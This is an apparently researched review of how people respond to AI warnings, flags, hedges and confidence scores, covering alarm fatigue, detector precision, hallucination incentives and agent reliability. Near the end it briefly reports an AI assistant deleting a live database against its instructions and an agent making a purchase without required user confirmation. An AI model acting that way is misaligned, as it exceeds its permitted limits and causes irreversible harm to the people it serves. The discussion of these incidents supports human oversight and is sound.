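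False alarms seemed to damage how people responded both to alerts and to their absence. People took about four times as long to report a fault after a correct alert. They also tracked the target badly before any alert had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the aid with misses and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The aid with false alarms never missed a fault, so people could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded.

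Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. False alarms may do more damage to trust in the aid as a whole because they are obvious at once, while people may not notice a miss until the trial ends. The aid with false alarms also interrupted people far more often. Or people may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. That would have been sensible, because this aid gave alerts in 72 of the 80 trials and nobody could know which eight would have none. The poor tracking is therefore weaker evidence of lost trust than it may seem. The evidence is also limited because each group had only about eight people.

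Eye movements showed a similar pattern. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), people flew simulated drones while an aid monitored the aircraft's systems. They looked less at a surveillance task when the aid missed faults, and were slower to look at the system display after an alert when it gave false alarms. According to Dixon and colleagues, the false alarms in that study also drew attention to the gauges and away from other tasks, which only misses should have done.

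Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used a design in which false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a task that resembles screening luggage. A red cue before an image meant "threat" and a green cue meant "no threat". The students learned the right answer after every trial. They also judged some images without cues, so the researchers could measure how far each cue shifted their answers.

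In two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time. Green cues were right 75% of the time in one of these groups and 95% in the other, but this difference had no detectable effect on how people responded to red cues. In both of the other groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. People relied on these green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but showed no sign of doing so when red cues were right 75% of the time.

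False alarms made people less willing to rely on the system's silence, even when false alarms were no more noticeable than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them reject its all-clear. In all four groups, people would have done better if they had simply obeyed the cues.

If the clinic's staff react in the same way, each false alarm creates more work than the check it triggers. Staff who see many false alarms may start checking unflagged images too, even though 98% of those outputs are correct.

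### How strong is the cry-wolf effect?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to a warning after many false ones. It contributes to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that nurses and doctors start to respond slowly or turn the volume down.

People can keep responding to warnings even when many are false. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the alerts from one aid were false, yet people still agreed with 93% of its correct alerts. They took about a second longer to check the gauge, then rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms. Flags on an AI's output are usually meant to prompt this kind of check, so flags that got this response would still be serving their purpose.

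Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) that also found that compliance was robust. A few misses were enough to reduce people's reliance on silence disproportionately, but compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of alarms that were right. Wiczorek and colleagues' own finding that compliance was stable is weaker evidence about the cry-wolf effect, because it comes from the groups whose red cues were always 90% accurate.

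In these laboratory tasks, people had a reason to attend to every trial. A nurse with several patients has to leave one to answer another's alarm, so each check disrupts care more as alarms become more frequent. If only 5% of alarms are real, answering one is still worthwhile when missing a real emergency would do more than 20 times as much harm as a check, as it surely would if a patient's heart had stopped. But the nurse may not have time to answer them all. Alarm fatigue is therefore most likely to do harm where emergencies are rare but serious.

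### Is there a minimum accuracy?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is no better than no aid. They based this figure on an informal analysis of 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency was considering whether to show more air traffic controllers the warnings from Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead when aircraft will come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. Across 12 studies, an aid began to help at 65% accuracy, close to the earlier estimate. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the threshold could be much lower.

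The more serious problem is that "accuracy" here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly gives no warning. A program can easily raise its score by not warning about two aircraft on opposite sides of a region. Conflict Probe scored above 72% when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of such cases and below 39% when they counted none, so the same program could pass or fail depending on how many easy cases the analysts included.

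In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. But people using the aid that gave false alarms took 1.91 seconds on average to report a fault, compared with 0.88 seconds for those using the aid that missed faults and 0.82 seconds for those without an aid.

The share of flags that are right would be a more useful figure for a clinic. Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum value of this share, but found no statistically reliable relationship between it and people's performance. Their data came from few studies and varied a great deal, so the share may still matter. Without a minimum value for it, though, the 70% estimate gives a developer little help in deciding how many false alarms users will tolerate.

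### A better model needs a more precise detector

A detector can become less useful when the model it monitors improves. Suppose the clinic's developer improves the model so that it gets 10 of the 1,000 images wrong instead of 100. The detector still flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, so it now flags 8 errors and 99 correct outputs. Only 8 of its 107 flags are right.

Checking all 107 flagged images costs 107 units, and the two unflagged errors add 20, for a total of 127. Ignoring every flag costs only 100, because the model makes 10 errors at 10 units each. Checking the flagged images saved the clinic 630 units before the improvement, but now it adds 27 units to the clinic's costs.

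| Errors in 1,000 images | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Cost of checking every flag | Cost of ignoring flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 370 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 235 | 500 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 154 | 200 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 127 | 100 |

The flags stop being worthwhile when the model makes fewer than about 14 errors. But the detector looks slightly better by the measure behind the 70% estimate, the share of images it gets right, which rises from 89% when the model makes 100 errors to 90% when it makes 10. With 10 errors, a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of images.

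The general rule follows from the earlier condition that a check is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds c/L, the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. Let e be the model's error rate, h the share of errors that the detector flags and f the share of correct outputs that it flags. Then

share of flags that are right = eh / [eh + (1 − e)f],

and this share exceeds c/L when

f < h × e/(1 − e) × (L/c − 1).

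With h = 0.8 and L/c = 10, if the model makes 100 errors, the detector can flag up to 80% of correct outputs before obeying the flags becomes worse than ignoring them. If the model makes 10 errors, the limit is 7.3%. For 47% of flags to be right in that case, as they were originally, the detector can flag only 9 of the 990 correct outputs, or 0.9%, which is about a tenth of its present rate. The total cost would then be 37 units.

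A developer without such a detector can raise the threshold of the existing one. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, the best threshold would flag about 14 correct outputs and slightly less than half of the errors, leaving most errors without a warning. The total would be about 72 units, which is still better than ignoring the flags. The errors a better model still makes may also be harder to detect, which would make even this estimate optimistic.

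Higher stakes change the result. If each error carries a loss of 50 units, the total loss is 207 units when staff check all 107 flagged images and 500 when they ignore the flags. They should then keep checking, even though more than nine in ten flags are wrong, and a cry-wolf effect that led them to stop would do harm.

Costs would also rise if staff stopped trusting unflagged outputs. With the better model, only 2 of the 893 unflagged outputs are wrong. But suppose the 99 false alarms led staff to check half of the unflagged outputs as well as all the flagged ones. At the original cost of 10 units per error, the total would rise to about 564 units, more than five times the cost of never checking.

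### Telling people to be sceptical

A developer whose flags are no longer useful might replace them with a general notice. A notice is easy to add and doesn't need a detector, but it may reduce the use of good and bad outputs equally.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a strong version of such a notice. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Participants first did the task alone, then in a later session judged 216 images with advice from a simulated AI.

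Before that session, the researchers told everyone that the AI was very good but might make some errors. They told one group simply to use its advice, and the other to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They also told the second group that the AI's errors could be obvious to people and that human intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones.

The sceptical instruction made almost no difference. People who received it followed 44% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 46% in the neutral group. For correct advice, the figures were 85% and 86%. On the main measure of accuracy, the sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice and was not clearly harmed less by wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau ran the experiment in four versions, and the instruction appeared to help in only one.

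Both groups knew that the AI could err, so the study compares a strong caution with a mild one and has no group without a caution. Peters and Scharlau liken their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, but they also cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce over-reliance. People may forget a warning they read once, 200 images earlier.

Paderborn University headlined its press release about the work, *AI study shows*, with the claim that warnings often miss their target. The experiments support this only for a general instruction given in advance. They did not include flags on particular outputs.

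### Trust that did not return

Peters and Scharlau also varied the accuracy of the AI's advice. The AI was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Over the next 72, its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%. It then returned to 90% for the last 72. Nobody told the participants about these changes, but they rated their trust and distrust five times during the session.

The fall to 75% did not noticeably affect the ratings. After the further falls, trust dropped and distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level when the AI improved. But people's performance returned to about the same level as before the bad period, and so did their own ratings of how much they used the advice.

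People therefore went back to using the AI without fully trusting it again. A developer would conclude that the bad period had done lasting harm or none, depending on whether they looked only at trust ratings or only at performance. However, the researchers measured trust with a single question and the recovery period was short, so the ratings might have recovered over a longer period of good advice.

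### Briefings and experience

A developer can also explain a system's limitations in more detail before people use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested several such briefings with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with an AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The reliability score reflected how closely the image matched the AI's training data, so a low score flagged an unusual image.

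One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A final group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Each person also received one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right.

For each case, people rated their trust in the AI's prediction and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured trust calibration as the distance between people's ratings and measures of the AI's actual performance. For the case-by-case trust ratings, the set of cases people saw explained on average about 31% of the variance in this distance, and the briefing added about 3%. Only the briefing on limitations produced reliably different results from the one without examples, and only in some analyses. The researchers conclude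 that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing they heard beforehand.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect of experience. Even if everyone gave a rating of 70% whatever they saw, the gap between rating and performance would vary between sets of cases because the AI's performance varied. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variance in the trust ratings themselves and the briefing explained another 5.4%, so by this measure experience and briefing had similarly small effects.

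Trust calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants did not find out which predictions were right. All participants also saw the reliability score, so the study can't show whether it helped. Because participants only rated the predictions, it is unclear whether a better briefing would have changed any decisions.

### Warning only when trust seems wrong

Systems usually show the same flags and notices to every user, but a flag doesn't help a dermatologist who was already going to check the image. Some researchers have therefore built systems that intervene only when the user's trust seems too high or too low. If this works, it could also reduce the number of warnings and so the risk of alarm fatigue.

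*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested the idea on two tasks. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

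The researchers then tried to counteract these tendencies. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table shows how results at those moments differed from those of people who received no such explanations. The ranges cover the different tasks and versions of the AI.

| User's trust | What the AI added | Change in the targeted error | Change in final accuracy |
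|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons against its answer | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

Giving the same explanations every time generally helped less, and constant supporting explanations made doctors' decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. People may also have read the counter-arguments less closely when they appeared every time. Both possibilities resemble the cry-wolf effect, but the study did not test either.

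The researchers also tested delays. A forced 10-second wait before the final decision reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. The message was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

Adaptive explanations also worked when a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, answered the science questions. When the person and the model disagreed at moments of low or high trust, final accuracy was 68% with adaptive explanations and 58% without. This comparison had only 30 people in each group.

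These results depend on conditions that most real systems lack. People learned the right answer and reported their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of the interaction instead, none of their five methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for either low or high trust. A method would score 0.5 if, for example, it found half of the moments of low trust and half of its detections were wrong. A system that used such a method would add the method's false alarms to those of the detector.

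High trust may also be justified. If the AI is far more accurate than the user, giving reasons against its answers could make the user rely on it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with what the system can do.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) show how hard it is to compare users' trust with a system's trustworthiness. They built a chatbot that estimated both and intervened when the two differed by more than a small amount. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance and law. The chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness started at 92.5%, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, while its estimates of users' trust started between 54% and 75%. It therefore classed all 15 people as trusting it too little before they had seen any answers. Its standard response to low trust was to tell users they could rely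 on it.

When a user's trust seemed too high, the chatbot warned that it could make mistakes and asked the user to verify its output. The estimate of the user's trust did not change on 21 of the 26 occasions when this warning appeared alone. With the researchers' thresholds, the system would have intervened on 103 of 144 steps, often enough to make an adaptive warning much like a permanent notice. The study was a test of the software, and a hidden researcher chose many of its responses, so the results are only weak evidence of how users react.

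Adaptive warnings also risk steering people rather than just informing them about an output. Srinivasan and Thomason's system chose whether to show arguments for or against an answer based on the user's level of trust. Users with low trust saw supporting arguments even when the answer was wrong. The researchers warn that others could use such methods to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. Even with disclosure, a company that earns more when people use its product would have a reason to correct low trust but not high trust.

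## How should chatbots and AI agents signal doubt?

Most of the flags described so far came from classifiers, which are systems that choose from a short list of answers, such as "cat" or "dog". A chatbot writes text. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a database, carries out a chain of actions. Users of both need to know which outputs to check, but the methods used for classifiers don't transfer easily.

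### What changes when the output is text?

A language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. None of these is the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, and is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" or "That would be Paris". Each sentence has a probability of 25%, although the only uncertainty is about the wording.

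If a long answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A warning on the whole answer would be justified, but it wouldn't help the reader find any errors.

Detecting unusual inputs is also less useful for chatbots. Almost any long message is new in some way, so a detector could flag nearly all of them. It could also miss a question that uses ordinary words but asks for a fact the model had little chance to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

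Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why they arise even when the training text contains no errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

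### Ways to signal doubt

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) divides methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty into three groups. Some use the token probabilities, some ask the model to state its confidence, and some compare several answers to the same question. For example, a model that gives the same date five times is more likely to be right than one that gives five different dates.

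The developer then has to decide what to show the user.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "I'm 70% sure" | The number may be no lower for wrong answers |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but…" | People may not read the phrase as intended |
| Agreement between repeated answers | "Four of five attempts gave this date" | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Marks on single claims | A highlighted date | Readers may assume that unmarked claims are correct |
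| Declining to answer | "I don't know" | Some of the withheld answers would have been right |
| Stopping to ask | "Which of these two accounts do you mean?" | Each question interrupts the user |

A model can also leave out the doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date. That answer is less informative but more likely to be true.

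### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The τ-bench set has 26 simulated airline customer service requests. The agents attempted each task five times and rated their own confidence after finishing.

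Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for how well this confidence indicates success. They measure it in three ways, each with a best possible score of 1:

- Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error.
- Discrimination is the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.
- The Brier score combines both. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is 1 minus the average of (c − y)².

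Suppose two agents each complete nine tasks out of ten. Agent A states 90% confidence every time. Agent B states 95% on the nine tasks it completes and 20% on the one it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Discrimination (ties count as half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Agent A is better calibrated, but only Agent B's confidence shows the user which task to check.

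The researchers use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, but it can rise just because an agent succeeds more often. An agent like A, which always states its true success rate, scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Its confidence is the same for every task, so it doesn't help anyone find a failure in either case.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Poor discrimination is a problem for flags because people can learn to correct for confidence that is consistently too high, as Li and Steyvers showed, but can do much less when confidence is a poor guide to which answers are more likely to be right.

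### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers unintentionally encourage overconfidence through the tests they use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, and even a less likely guess never scores worse than declining to answer. Developers who use these scores to choose models and training methods will tend to favor guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

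Their solution is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer with probability q of being right earns

q − (1 − q)L

points on average. This is positive only if q > L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With a penalty of 1, the 30% guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and declining would be better.

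OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table show the published results under different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
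| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini scores higher than the more cautious model despite making almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it scores far lower. Even the more cautious model would then have scored higher by declining every question, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right. But nobody had told either model about a penalty, so the table doesn't show how they would have responded to one.

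A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes an experiment in which the researchers did state the scoring rules. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for errors was higher. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right in the first case and fewer than 90% in the second.

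This overconfidence may be consistent with the improved calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found, because the questions and the skill tested were different. A model might rate its finished work fairly accurately and still answer questions it would do better to decline.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy: they had the same four models generate two answers and decline if the answers were inconsistent. Without stated rules, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rules gave credit for declining, it raised every model's score.

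This supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look good. It doesn't show how much of today's guessing results from scoring, because that would require training otherwise similar models under different scoring rules. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA, so developers consider more than accuracy on such tests.

### Does "I'm not sure, but…" help?

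Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedged wording with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

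| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answers that were right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects on both. People without AI did best, since they weren't exposed to its four wrong answers.

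The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The first-person hedges probably helped by making people more careful. People who saw them reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they also got more questions right (44%) than people who never saw hedges (33%). This suggests that the hedges made them warier of the AI in general, which was sensible because it was wrong half the time.

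A more accurate AI would need to target its hedges better at its wrong answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, hedging at random would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis and the differences are small.

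The exact phrase also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for both "I'm fairly sure it's" and the plain "I would answer it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The order of similar phrases could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is very large.

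### What people read into an explanation

A model may have useful information about its own errors that never reaches the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using experiments with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

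Participants read the model's explanation of each answer, but not the probability it assigned, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 75% to 78%, compared with only 59% to 60% for people's estimates, which was not much better than guessing. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

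In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. People were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that explains a doubtful answer at length may therefore partly undo its own hedge.

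Steyvers and colleagues then used these data to simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. They kept only the responses to explanations where the wording and confidence agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer themselves, their choices did not become more accurate.

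Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their answers. A warning is more useful to someone who has another way to find the answer.

### Marks inside an answer

A long answer can be partly right, so marking the doubtful parts seems better than hedging the whole answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw individual words shaded by their token probabilities. Everyone could open the links in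 the answer or search the web.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading did not make people more selective about when to agree.

The diagram led people to check less. Those who saw it opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their final answers. One participant said they had not checked because the AI seemed to summarise all the key information. People may have taken the diagram as a sign that somebody had already checked the answer.

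These results don't rule out marks on single claims. The researchers deliberately used the kind of uncertainty estimates that current methods produce, which are often overconfident, so more accurate estimates might have worked better. The displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers calculated the scores, so the effects may come from the diagram or the shading rather than from how finely each display divided the answer. But developers can't assume that more detail about uncertainty will make people check more.

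### Letting an AI answer for you

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people deciding whether to let an AI act alone and whether to follow its advice. Twenty-three experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 AI agents, built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On some questions, human and AI players raced to answer first, and a wrong answer shut out the player's whole team. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one match, an AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

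Muting their AIs helped eight of the nine teams, compared with leaving them on throughout. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost points for the team. Teams had to learn from errors because they decided whether to trust the AI before seeing its answer or its confidence.

On other questions, each team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. The final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for the teams' first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen AI suggestion.

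The confidence scores contributed little to this success. Teams cited them in only 2% of their decisions to revise an answer, and those decisions were right 52% of the time. One problem was that different developers had built the agents, so their scores weren't comparable. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly suggested nitrogen with 87%.

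Teams paid more attention to whether the AIs agreed. They switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when only one did. Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct alternative in 64.5% of cases.

### How an agent's early mistake spreads

An agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones. Suppose an agent arranging a conference trip misreads the date in step 3 of 20. It then finds a flight, a hotel and a train, all for the wrong week. Each later step is consistent with the misread date, so checking any one of them against the agent's notes won't reveal the mistake. The safeguard on the Royal Majesty failed in a similar way, because it compared two position estimates that relied on the same data.

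The best time to ask the user depends on how much work an error would waste. Suppose that in a 20-step task, redoing a step counts as 1 unit of work and asking the user counts as 2. A wrong date in step 3 that nobody notices until the end wastes 18 units. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, the agent should ask at step 3 if the chance of error is above 2/18, or 11%. At step 16, only five steps are at risk, so the threshold is 40%. Asking at every step would take 40 units, twice as much as redoing the whole task.

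Irreversible actions need a much lower threshold for signaling doubt, even at the end of a task. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. The software around the agent should block such actions until a person approves them, because a signal of doubt isn't enough.

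The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study rated their confidence after finishing, so the ratings could help a user decide whether to check the completed trip but couldn't stop the agent from paying for the wrong hotel. The study doesn't measure whether agents can recognise a mistake halfway through a task.

The researchers recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act with less supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but may be unacceptable in customer service if it issues refunds on its own.

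### Developers' guidelines and the cost of caution

AI companies publish guidelines for how their models should handle doubt. OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, it is "better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification" than to confidently state something that could be wrong. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence.

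The experiments support the general aim, since first-person hedges reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' study. But Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, point out that the company only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't settle whether a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Calibration isn't sufficient either, as the example of Agent A showed.

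One objection is that a model that keeps expressing doubt is less useful. People who saw first-person hedges wanted to use the system less, and one of them described it as "very non-committal in its answers". Declining to answer also withholds some correct answers, as the experiment with two generated answers showed. If nearly every answer carries a hedge, the hedges act as a general notice that people may learn to ignore.

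How much usefulness a model loses by expressing doubt depends on when it does so. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini but 49 fewer wrong ones. For most purposes that is a good trade, although the two models differ in other ways and everyday questions are often easier than SimpleQA's. A model can also give a less precise answer or a clearly marked guess instead of refusing. When errors do little harm, as in brainstorming names for a cat, the user can ask it to guess.

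Better wording might reduce the loss too, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest this is difficult. The impersonal hedges they tested didn't make people less willing to use the system, but they didn't significantly improve accuracy either.
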